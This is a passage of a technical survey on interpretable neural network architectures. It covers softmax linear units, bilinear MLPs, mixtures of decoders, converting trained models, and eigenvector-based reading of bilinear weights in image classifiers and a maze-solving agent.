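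Doubling an angle is quadratic in its cosine and sine, since $\cos 2\theta = (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$ and $\sin 2\theta = 2\sin\theta\cos\theta$. Two hidden units in a bilinear layer could double the angle exactly, apart from a scale factor, and one could read the operation from their weights.

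## Choosing and training a replacement for the activation function

Researchers who train their own models can replace the activation function instead of working around it when they trace computation. Softmax linear units are still nonlinear, but they give more neurons a clear meaning. Bilinear layers make the weights readable, but the neurons stay as hard to interpret as before. Mixtures of decoders instead keep the original activation function and divide the layer's work among thousands of specialised parts.

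### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, argued that people who reverse-engineer networks should also design them. Many architectures may perform about equally well and still differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. Their own design, SoLU, starts from the fact that GELU is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, and puts a softmax in place of the sigmoid:

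$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax runs over all the neurons in the layer, so SoLU isn't strictly elementwise. Neurons with large inputs suppress the others. A feature that strongly activates one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. This should make the model more likely to represent each important feature with its own neuron.

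On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret but hurt performance. SoLU models generally did only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. They hoped it would help with optimisation, but later concluded that at least part of the improvement came from allowing superposition again.

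For example, the table shows two inputs to a layer with four neurons. Both have length 4, but the first is concentrated in one neuron and the second is spread over all four.

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | (0.98, 0.98, −0.02, −0.02) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU cuts the length of the spread vector from 4 to 1.39 but leaves the concentrated one at 3.79. Normalisation then gives both a length of 2. In this example it also restores the spread vector's original direction, so later layers can read the feature as before. Elhage and colleagues looked at the activations before normalisation, where the feature appears only as small values that are easy to overlook.

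With SoLU, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60% in blinded experiments, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. Loss was about the same as in ordinary models. Elhage and colleagues considered SoLU a net improvement but warned that it might make some features harder to find.

SoLU doesn't make a computation easier to trace through the weights, though. It makes each neuron's output depend on the inputs to all the others, so multiplying matrices through the layer is even less feasible. Elhage and colleagues believed that researchers had to understand an MLP's activations because its nonlinearity ruled out the kind of rewriting that had worked for attention-only models. That kind of rewriting is possible, however, if the layer is made of products.

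### Squares and products

The simplest such layer squares each hidden unit. As in the earlier three-input example, squaring produces interactions only between pairs of inputs. A square is never negative, so any minus signs must come from the down-projection.

A bilinear layer generalises this by letting the two factors differ. With $L$ and $R$ for the two up-projections and $D$ for the down-projection, it computes

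$$D(Lx \odot Rx)$$

and it becomes a squared layer when $L = R$. The two designs can represent the same functions if the squared layer is wide enough, because any product is a difference of two squares:

$$(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x) = \tfrac14\big((l \cdot x + r \cdot x)^2 - (l \cdot x - r \cdot x)^2\big)$$

For readings of 3 and 2, the product is $((3 + 2)^2 - (3 - 2)^2)/4 = (25 - 1)/4 = 6$. Representing the product this way takes two squared units, each with one vector for reading and one for writing, so it needs four vectors where a bilinear unit needs three. A bilinear unit also has the same matrices as a SwiGLU unit, so a developer who already uses SwiGLU only has to remove the Swish function.

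Leaving out the Swish makes the two factors interchangeable. If a bilinear unit's readings are 2 and −3, its output is −6 regardless of which matrix produces which reading. Doubling one reading and halving the other doesn't change the output either. With Swish on the second factor, the output is $2 \times \text{Swish}(-3) = -0.28$, but swapping the readings gives $-3 \times \text{Swish}(2) = -5.28$. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) suggests that breaking these symmetries may help explain why gated layers work well, but offers no experiments to test this.

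Because of the symmetry, many different pairs of $L$ and $R$ describe the same layer. A single row of either matrix is therefore less informative than the interaction matrix built from both.

### Mixtures of decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, kept the activation function and changed what comes after it. They wanted a sparse, readable replacement for an MLP that would lose less accuracy than a transcoder. A transcoder with $K$ active features outputs a combination of only $K$ fixed vectors. If $K$ is small enough for a person to follow the computation, this may be too few vectors to reproduce what the MLP does.

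A mixture of decoders makes whole linear maps, called experts, the units of sparsity:

$$\text{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\, W_n^T z, \qquad z = \phi(E^T x)$$

The hidden units $z$ come from an ordinary up-projection $E^T$ and activation function $\phi$, and usually all are active. A separate gating matrix takes $x$ as input and produces the coefficients $a_n$, only a few of which are nonzero. Each active expert then applies its own down-projection to all of $z$.

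Tens of thousands of separate down-projections would need far too many parameters. For GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 hidden units and 768 output dimensions, the 21,490 experts that Oldfield and colleagues used would need about 51 billion. They instead define each expert as a shared matrix $D$ whose outputs are rescaled by a vector $c_n$:

$$W_n = D\, \text{diag}(c_n)$$

This reduces the 51 billion to about 19 million. If the shared matrix outputs (3, 2) and the only active expert has scales (1, 0.5) and a coefficient of 2, the layer outputs (6, 2). As long as no entry of $c_n$ is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, so even one active expert can produce outputs in as many independent directions as the original down-projection.

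Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers on 480 million tokens, across four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtures of decoders reproduced the MLPs more accurately than transcoders with the same sparsity and parameter count, and did about as well on 34 tests of whether their features were specialised and could steer the model. Researchers can use an accurate replacement in place of the MLP, but they have to run a poor one alongside the original model, which takes more computation.

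The hidden units in a mixture of decoders still pass through GELU or, for Llama, a SwiGLU gate. Versions with ReLU were much less accurate. The mixture shows which experts respond to an input, but what an expert receives still depends on the activation function, so the weights alone don't reveal how it computes its output. The experts are also not fully independent, since they all share $D$ and differ only in how they rescale its outputs.

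### Building a bilinear transformer

To turn a SwiGLU architecture into a bilinear one, we remove the Swish and keep the three matrices at the same width. Pearce and colleagues did this for a six-layer model of about 33 million parameters, with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 hidden units, trained on short children's stories. They also trained models with 162 and 335 million parameters on about 32 billion tokens of web text. These models had bilinear MLPs and the same depths as GPT-2-style models.

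Starting from an ordinary MLP takes more thought because the bilinear layer adds a matrix. If the stream has $d$ dimensions, a standard transformer layer has about $4d^2$ weights in attention and $8d^2$ in an MLP with $4d$ hidden units. The options are:

| Hidden units in the bilinear layer | Weights in the transformer layer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| $4d$ | $16d^2$ | 33% |
| $3d$ | $13d^2$ | 8% |
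| $\tfrac83 d$ | $12d^2$ | none |

Shazeer's comparison used the last option. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, chose $3d$ for a small language model and accepted the 8%. In limited tests at equal parameter counts, their bilinear layers outperformed ReLU layers.

Biases affect a bilinear layer differently from an ordinary one. Without them, every term in the output is quadratic, so the layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. With biases $b$ and $c$, each hidden unit also gains linear and constant terms:

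$$(Lx + b) \odot (Rx + c) = Lx \odot Rx + \big(c \odot Lx + b \odot Rx\big) + b \odot c$$

Adding biases to a bilinear layer introduces linear and constant terms, as when $(2x + 1)(x + 3)$ expands to $2x^2 + 7x + 3$. The expansion is still exact, so the weights remain readable. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because doing so didn't hurt performance. One reason may be that the residual stream already carries a linear copy of the input past each layer. Biases did help in a toy task where the model had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a hidden target. That decision needs a threshold, which a purely quadratic layer can only approximate with patterns that don't generalise well. Pearce and colleagues report that even when biases are available, training often fails to use them and produces quadratic approximations instead.

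Normalisation should stay in any model with several layers. Doubling the input to a bilinear layer without biases quadruples its output, and with three such layers in a row and no skip connections, the final output grows by a factor of 256. Dividing each position's vector by its own size limits this growth. Dividing by an average over many examples would still let an unusually large vector grow uncontrollably. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg removed normalisation from a one-layer language model without affecting its validation loss, but growth can't compound across layers when there is only one. Dividing by each vector's own size does reintroduce an operation that isn't a polynomial.

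Training choices also affect how readable the weights are. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained image classifiers with random noise added to each layer's inputs. Accuracy on held-out handwritten digits rose from 98.05% to 98.34%, and the weights stopped responding to the rarely used pixels at the edges of the image. Adding a penalty on large weights made the patterns in the weights even cleaner but cancelled the gain in accuracy. They found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made no visible difference.

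### How much performance a bilinear layer loses

Shazeer's experiment is still the most detailed comparison of these layers in one setting. He trained models with a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder to fill in missing stretches of text, and matched all the models for parameters and computation. The last column converts the fully trained models' scores to perplexity.

| Layer | Log-perplexity, 65,536 steps | Log-perplexity, 524,288 steps | Final perplexity |
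|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 | 5.35 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 | 5.36 |
| Sigmoid gate (GLU) | 1.982 | 1.663 | 5.28 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 | 5.20 |
| ReLU gate | 1.953 | 1.645 | 5.18 |
| Swish gate (SwiGLU) | 1.944 | 1.636 | 5.13 |
| GELU gate | 1.942 | 1.633 | 5.12 |

The bilinear model's perplexity was 2.9% lower than the ReLU model's and 1.2% higher than the SwiGLU model's. About 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU in log-perplexity remains without the Swish. The bilinear layer also outperformed the original GLU, so a sigmoid on the gate was worse than no activation function.

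Shazeer repeated only the shorter runs, four times for each type of layer, and they varied by 0.003 to 0.010. The difference of 0.003 between the bilinear layer and the ReLU gate after full training is therefore too small to mean much. After fine-tuning, the bilinear model had the highest exact-match score of any model on a question-answering test, 83.82%. On the GLUE collection of language tasks, it averaged 83.79, level with ReLU at 83.80 and below SwiGLU at 84.36. On the harder SuperGLUE collection, it scored 73.81, between ReLU's 72.76 and SwiGLU's 74.56.

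A separate comparison also found that gated layers outperform ordinary ones. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a final loss of 1.806 for SwiGLU in models of 223 million parameters, against 1.865 for the ordinary transformer. Researchers still lack a good explanation for this advantage, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*.

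Balogh cites the success of bilinear layers to explain why linear maps can approximate MLPs so well, reasoning that if removing the activation function barely reduces performance, a linear approximation should capture most of what the layer does. But a bilinear layer without biases has no linear part. The success of bilinear layers shows that a product can replace the activation function, not that a model can do without nonlinearity.

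Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear, ReLU-gated and SwiGLU layers in six-layer models of about 30 million parameters trained on children's stories. All three layer types have the same matrices, so the models had the same number of parameters.

| Comparison | Bilinear loss | ReLU gate loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

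SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but each step took longer, which cancelled the advantage. The equal-data result is more reliable because training time depends on the software. At each position, the three matrices need about 3.1 million multiplications, while Swish processes only 2,048 numbers. Most of the time Swish takes is probably spent moving those numbers in and out of memory, and software that combines the operations could avoid much of that. Pearce and colleagues note that such an improvement might change the result.

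A language model with about 500 million parameters needed about as many training steps with bilinear MLPs as with SwiGLU to reach a loss of 3.0 on web text. Also replacing softmax attention with a product required slightly more steps. These were informal single runs, and the training settings came from code tuned for a smaller, conventional model. The product-based versions had done much worse in earlier runs nearer the size of GPT-2 Small, possibly because the settings suited softmax attention best at that size.

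Bilinear models stop improving sooner than ReLU models when training makes many passes over a small dataset. This may matter less for frontier language models, which train on far more text, but it could matter for a specialised model with few training examples.

Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of frontier models. A difference of about 1% at 200 or 500 million parameters might shrink or grow with size, and these experiments are too few, and differ too much in data and training settings, to extrapolate a trend.

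### Converting a trained model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so it would help to convert an existing one. Simply deleting the activation function doesn't work. *GatedV* (2026) describes language models trained with Swish applied to the values (the vectors that an attention head copies between positions) in every attention layer. Removing Swish without further training raised perplexity from 19.7 to about 4,300. Adding it to models trained without it raised perplexity from 20.2 to about 103. This experiment tested attention, not MLPs, but in both attention and MLPs the other weights have adapted to the function.

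A Swish activation can be removed gradually by lowering its parameter $\beta$ from the usual 1 to 0. At 0, Swish becomes the line $x/2$, and the factor of one half can go into the down-projection, leaving an ordinary bilinear layer. The table shows how a unit changes as $\beta$ falls when its ungated reading is 2 and the reading that passes through Swish is 3 or −3.

| $\beta$ | Output for a gate reading of 3 | Output for a gate reading of −3 |
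|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.72 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 4.91 | −1.09 |
| 0 | 3 | −3 |

The negative reading nearly switches the unit off at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0$ it has as strong an effect as the positive reading, with the opposite sign. Fine-tuning has to change the weights so that the model no longer relies on units being off.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used a single GPU to convert TinyLlama-1.1B, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. In one run they lowered $\beta$ steadily over about 105 million tokens of web text, and in another they set it to zero at the start. Both runs ended with the same loss, so the gradual schedule had no clear benefit in this case. They then continued training from a checkpoint with $\beta = 0$.

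| Version of TinyLlama | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned on 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear, fine-tuned on 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear, fine-tuned on 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

TinyLlama's pretraining data differed from this text, so the proper baseline is the original model fine-tuned on it, as in Balogh's experiments. The bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the baseline's after 105 million tokens and 0.060 higher after 500 million, making its perplexity about 17% and 6% higher, respectively. The bilinear model was still improving at 500 million tokens, although the baseline had stopped improving by 105 million.

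Pearce and colleagues repeated the conversion in their later paper, lowering $\beta$ over the first 120 million tokens and training for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a baseline given the same training with $\beta$ unchanged. They expect longer training and a better schedule to narrow the gap.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg say the converted model reached the loss expected of a bilinear model trained from scratch, but they had no such model at this size to compare it with. In the smaller comparisons, bilinear models trained from scratch had losses only 0.012 to 0.016 above SwiGLU's. The conversion seems to have left a gap several times larger, though the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the datasets differ. Still, the conversion used only about one six-thousandth as many tokens as the original pretraining.

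A low loss is weak evidence that a converted model still works the same way as the original. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that fine-tuning may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably. A circuit found in the bilinear version may therefore not exist in the original, and researchers would have to test for it there.

### Would anyone use it?

Even a complete explanation of a bilinear model may seem of little value, because nobody uses the model and the SwiGLU models in wide use still have an activation function in every MLP.

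One response is that developers could switch to a more readable architecture. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg argue that such an architecture will spread only if it performs comparably and trains efficiently, and they see bilinear transformers as a candidate because converting a model takes so little compute. The measured performance losses are small enough to make this plausible, but developers also compete over small improvements. *GatedV* added an activation function to attention because it lowered perplexity by about 2%, more than the 1.2% by which Shazeer's bilinear model trailed SwiGLU. SoLU is also a discouraging precedent, because SwiGLU became the standard even though Elhage, Hume and colleagues reported in 2022 that SoLU caused no loss of performance.

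Bilinear models can be useful to researchers without being widely deployed. When the weights give an exact formula for a layer, researchers can check whether an activation-based tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, finds the interactions in that formula. They have no such reference for an ordinary MLP. Findings about features and circuits may carry over to other architectures, but each case needs its own evidence because a model with different layers could solve the same task differently.

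A more commercial argument is that some buyers would accept a less capable model if engineers could inspect it thoroughly. Inspection matters more for a driving system, whose errors can kill someone, than for a system that writes mathematical proofs a computer will check anyway. For a task like driving, a small bilinear network trained only for that task might justify losing a few percent in performance, or considerably more. This depends on whether reading the weights makes a network more reliable in practice, which nobody has yet shown for bilinear models, and on whether the task has enough data, since bilinear models are weak on small datasets.

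For existing language models, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suggest deploying the converted version and studying it directly. An explanation would then apply to the model that people run, but the conversion requires extra fine-tuning and results in a somewhat higher loss.

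## Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

Using a bilinear layer slightly reduces performance, but it should let researchers read the layer's weights. Sharkey proposed the basic idea in 2023 and showed that a three-index array of numbers and ordinary linear operations completely describe the layer, even though it is nonlinear. Pearce and colleagues developed this into a working method. It condenses everything a layer contributes to one chosen output into a single matrix, then splits that matrix into a ranked list of input patterns.

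### One matrix for each output

With $L$ and $R$ for the two up-projections and $D$ for the down-projection, a bilinear layer computes $D(Lx \odot Rx)$. Choose a direction $u$ in the space of its outputs, such as the direction that raises the score of the digit 3. Hidden unit $k$ multiplies two readings of the input, $l_k \cdot x$ and $r_k \cdot x$, where $l_k$ and $r_k$ are the $k$th rows of $L$ and $R$. The product counts towards $u$ with a weight $c_k$, the $k$th entry of $D^T u$. Adding up the units gives

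$$u^T D(Lx \odot Rx) = \sum_k c_k\,(l_k \cdot x)(r_k \cdot x) = x^T M x, \qquad M = \sum_k c_k\, l_k r_k^T$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is the coefficient of $x_i x_j$. Since $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are the same number, the output depends only on the sum $M_{ij} + M_{ji}$. Symmetrisation splits this sum equally between the two entries:

$$Q = \tfrac12 (M + M^T)$$

For every input, $x^T Q x$ equals $x^T M x$. The matrix $Q$ is the interaction matrix for the direction $u$.

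Symmetrisation also removes the ambiguity between $L$ and $R$, because swapping them transposes $M$, which leaves $Q$ unchanged. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their interaction matrices $Q$ agree for every output.

Stacking the interaction matrices of all the outputs gives the bilinear tensor, with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the tensor has about 134 million entries, while $L$, $R$ and $D$ together have about 3.1 million. So researchers rarely write out the whole tensor, since they can choose $u$ and compute only its matrix, which here has 262,144 entries. The sum or difference of two symmetric matrices is also symmetric, so, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues note in *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024), subtracting one output's matrix from another's shows what raises the second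 output relative to the first.

The path expansion of Elhage and colleagues can now continue through the MLP. In a one-layer transformer, the vector that enters the MLP is a sum of contributions $x_p$, one from the current token and one from each attention head. The MLP's output along $u$ is then

$$x^T Q x = \sum_p \sum_q x_p^T Q\, x_q$$

Sharkey writes out these terms for the whole model. Some pair the current token with itself, some pair it with a head's output, and the rest pair the outputs of two heads. With 12 heads there are 13 contributions and 91 distinct pairs. As before, the formula is exact only if the attention patterns are frozen.

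### Eigenvectors and a worked AND

A matrix with 262,144 entries is too large to read one entry at a time. Because $Q$ is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1, and

$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\, v_i v_i^T, \qquad x^T Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. Its contribution to the output is its eigenvalue times the square of its dot product with the input. The contributions add up because no term involves two different eigenvectors. A positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and a negative one can only lower it. Keeping the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best rank-$k$ approximation to $Q$.

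The smallest interesting case is a layer that outputs $x_1 x_2$. Its interaction matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are +0.5, with an eigenvector along $(1, 1)$, and −0.5, with an eigenvector along $(1, -1)$. Scaling both eigenvectors to length 1 gives these contributions:

| Input | From (1, 1) | From (1, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
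| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For inputs of 0 and 1, the layer computes a logical AND. Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. When both inputs are present, the overlap with $(1, 1)$ doubles, which quadruples its contribution, and the overlap with $(1, -1)$ disappears. An AND-like computation therefore shows up as one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The analogy fails in the last row of the table, where two negative inputs also give an output of 1.

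The same pattern holds for any single hidden unit. The product $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

$$\tfrac12\big(l \cdot r \pm \lVert l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert\big)$$

and unless $l$ and $r$ point along the same line, one is positive and the other negative.

The eigenvalues alone don't identify an AND. The function $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ also has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, but its eigenvectors lie along $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the first input raises the output and the second lowers it. Telling the two functions apart requires checking where the features lie relative to the eigenvectors. A function with a single nonzero eigenvalue can also compute a logical operation. The function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, with an eigenvector along $(1, -1)$, and for inputs of 0 and 1 it is an exclusive OR (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is present.

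### Biases and unknown outputs

To include the linear and constant terms that biases create, Pearce and colleagues add a constant 1 to the end of the input and attach each bias to its own weight matrix as an extra column. (The paper's formula prints the second bias in both places, which is a slip.) The interaction matrix gains one row and one column. For the earlier example, $2x^2 + 7x + 3$, it becomes

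$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3.5 \\ 3.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the linear coefficient split between the two off-diagonal entries and the constant in the corner. The eigenvectors then have an entry for the constant too, so each contribution has the form $\lambda(v \cdot x + v_0)^2$.

Everything so far assumes that the researcher knows which output direction to study. When the researcher doesn't know, a higher-order singular value decomposition can suggest directions. Sharkey had listed this as a possible tool, and Pearce and colleagues use a simple version. They flatten each output's interaction matrix into a row, stack the rows, and apply an ordinary singular value decomposition. Each component consists of an output direction, an interaction matrix and a number that measures its importance. If two outputs both compute $x_1 x_2$, for example, their rows are identical, and the decomposition finds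 one component that writes equally to both. Analysing the outputs separately would find the same two eigenvectors twice.

Pearce and colleagues applied this technique to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. The researchers found these directions no easier to interpret than the eigenvectors for each digit, but they expect the technique to be more useful, and to require more computation, when there are many more outputs.

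### Patterns in image classifiers

The main image experiments use small networks with an embedding, one bilinear layer and a final linear layer that scores each class. Some networks classify MNIST digits and others classify clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The final layer supplies a direction $u$ for each class. The embedding weights map each eigenvector back to pixels, so a person can view it as an image with positive and negative regions.

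For most digits, the top positive eigenvector shows either a characteristic curve or something like a typical drawing of the digit. For clothing, the eigenvectors respond to edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

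An eigenvector can be misleading when read on its own. In the earlier work by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which 4s have and 1s lack, so the two probably cancel on a 4. In another case, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 much less than the other digits.

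The top eigenvectors are similar across training runs. Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size from different random starting points, and their top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in the space of 784 pixels would rarely have a similarity above 0.1. Similarity was generally higher in larger networks. It was lower between networks of different sizes. When Pearce, Dooms and Rigg compared networks with 30 and 300 dimensions, even the best matches among the top eigenvectors had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6.

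Most of the eigenvectors hardly affect accuracy. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. In the later experiments, a handful per digit was enough to keep the accuracy loss to about 0.01%. This supports using the size of an eigenvalue to judge how important its eigenvector is, at least for a task this easy.

The later paper gives conflicting accounts of how training affects the number of eigenvectors that matter. Its main text says that adding noise to the training images leaves fewer large eigenvalues. The appendix it cites reports that noise increases the number of eigenvectors that matter, though it makes individual eigenvectors sparser, and that weight decay reduces the number. The appendix is probably the better guide because it describes the measurement itself.

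### Recovering a hidden rule

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a digit classifier, so it is hard to tell whether the eigenvectors give the right one. A public interpretability challenge provides a better test. Contestants had to work out the rule used to label a set of MNIST images. The label was "true" if an image resembled either one particular drawing of a 1 or that drawing's negative. Earlier researchers had solved the challenge by combining methods, and needed the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

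Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to the challenge's original network because it wasn't bilinear, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. They decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the others close to zero. The top eigenvector was a picture of the hidden 1, and it alone was enough to perform the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit chance features of the training images, and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

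The method succeeded in recovering the rule from the weights alone, but the task suits it unusually well. An eigenvector's contribution is squared, so a strong match with its positive regions has the same effect as a strong match with its negative regions. This is almost exactly the rule the network had to learn. A rule that is far from quadratic would be a harder test.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, which are faint patterns that make the network misclassify an image when added to it. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so using one as the mask could activate several. For example, if two eigenvectors are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, adding $v_1$ to an image raises the image's dot product with $v_1$ by 1, but also raises its dot product with $v_2$ by 0.6. Adding the mask $(1, -0.75)$ instead raises the dot product with $v_1$ by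 1 and leaves the dot product with $v_2$ unchanged. A matrix pseudoinverse gives such masks for a whole set of eigenvectors, and Pearce and colleagues applied it to the top ten positive ones.

A mask built to make the network answer 3 looked nothing like a 3, but it lowered accuracy much more than the same pixels in random order, and many of the new answers were 3. This happened even though the network had been trained on noisy images. A mask confined to the edge pixels also worked on a network trained without noise, whose eigenvectors had large values near the edges of the image.

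Pearce and colleagues built the masks without any training and without running the network on an image. They did need data to choose the edge pixels, because they selected those that are active in fewer than 1% of images. The experiment shows that the eigenvectors affect the network's behaviour as predicted, which is stronger evidence than their resemblance to digits.

### Convolutions in a maze-solving agent

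Many image networks use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. A bilinear convolution multiplies the results of two filters. Each output is a quadratic function of a small patch of the image, so it has an interaction matrix whose eigenvectors are also filters. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, call these eigenfilters and use them to study agents that learn to play simple video games by trial and error. In four games at the easy setting, their bilinear agent did at least as well as a similar ReLU agent.

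In one of the games, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. To get an output direction, Oozeer and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, to detect cheese at one position. They trained it on 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They split the probe into components, took the most important one, and decomposed the preceding bilinear layer along it. The top positive eigenfilter responded to several patterns but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter suppressed the other patterns without cancelling the response to the cheese, so the two filters together acted as a cheese detector.

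That component accounts for only 30% of the probe, and it takes 16 components to reach 90%. It is also unclear how much the bilinear layers contribute to what the probe detects. Probes on the residual stream had F1 scores, which penalize both missed detections and false alarms, close to 100%. Probes on the output of the bilinear convolutions alone scored between 0 and 69%, compared with 67% for always answering "cheese". The skip connections around these layers probably carry most of the information about the cheese.

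Oozeer and colleagues also removed eigenfilters to see how many the agent needs. Each output channel is the product of two filters, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping both leaves the layer unchanged. The agent therefore performed as well as before when they kept two eigenfilters per channel in every layer. When they kept only one per channel, it still solved the mazes but made some wrong moves.

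The result for the agent's final bilinear layer is more informative because each action in that layer combines many hidden units and has many sizeable eigenvalues. With only the top eigenvector kept for each action, the agent's success rate stayed near 100%.

### What the eigenvectors can hide

The decomposition is exact, but this doesn't guarantee that its parts are the features the network uses. Eigenvectors of the same matrix are always perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap. Suppose that an output detects two features with directions $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ by computing $(f_1 \cdot x)^2 + (f_2 \cdot x)^2$. Then

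$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors along $(2, 1)$, the direction of $f_1 + f_2$, and $(1, -2)$, the direction of $f_1 - f_2$. The formula gives the right output for every input, but neither eigenvector is a feature. If the features were perpendicular and equally strong, the eigenvalues would be equal, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane would serve as eigenvectors.

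An eigenvector can also have more than one meaning. In the digit classifier of Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, one eigenvector for the digit 1 showed a 1 slanted one way in its positive region and a 1 slanted another way in its negative region. Either drawing activates the eigenvector, because squaring removes the sign.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect eigenvectors to merge several features more often when inputs are sparse. If each digit appeared in only one quarter of the image, for example, they think a single eigenvector might contain a separate feature for each quarter. Merging sparse features would introduce little error, because two features with strengths $a$ and $b$ produce $(a + b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$, and the unwanted term $2ab$ is zero whenever only one of them is present. Language is sparse, since any one passage contains few of the words and topics that a model can represent. Pearce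 and colleagues suggest decomposing the tensor with methods like those used in sparse autoencoders, which would not force the patterns to be perpendicular.

A more practical limit is that the method needs an output direction to explain. A classifier with one hidden layer has an obvious direction for each class, but a layer in the middle of a deep network writes to the residual stream, which has no labelled directions. In language models, Pearce and colleagues take their directions from sparse autoencoders. The interactions still come from the weights, but the choice of which directions to explain then depends on the text used to train the autoencoder.

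### Do bilinear networks learn simpler algorithms?

A network's algorithm can be readable without being simple. Bilinear networks might learn simpler algorithms than other networks, or they might learn much the same algorithms in a form that is easier to read.

A small experiment favours the second possibility. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, trained gated layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a mild activation function on the gate, then computed the eigenvectors of the weights ignoring that function. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network, and the others at least 0.5. On Fashion-MNIST, their layer reached 86.2% accuracy, against 84.6% for the bilinear layer and 86.8% for SwiGLU.

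However, the eigenvectors no longer give this layer's exact output. The function turns a reading of 0.2 into about 0.17 but a reading of 4 into only 1.33, so the eigenvectors' contributions don't add up to the layer's output. The same comparison for SwiGLU or ReLU gates would show whether the similarity depends on Abohwo and Mosen's function, but they did not report one.

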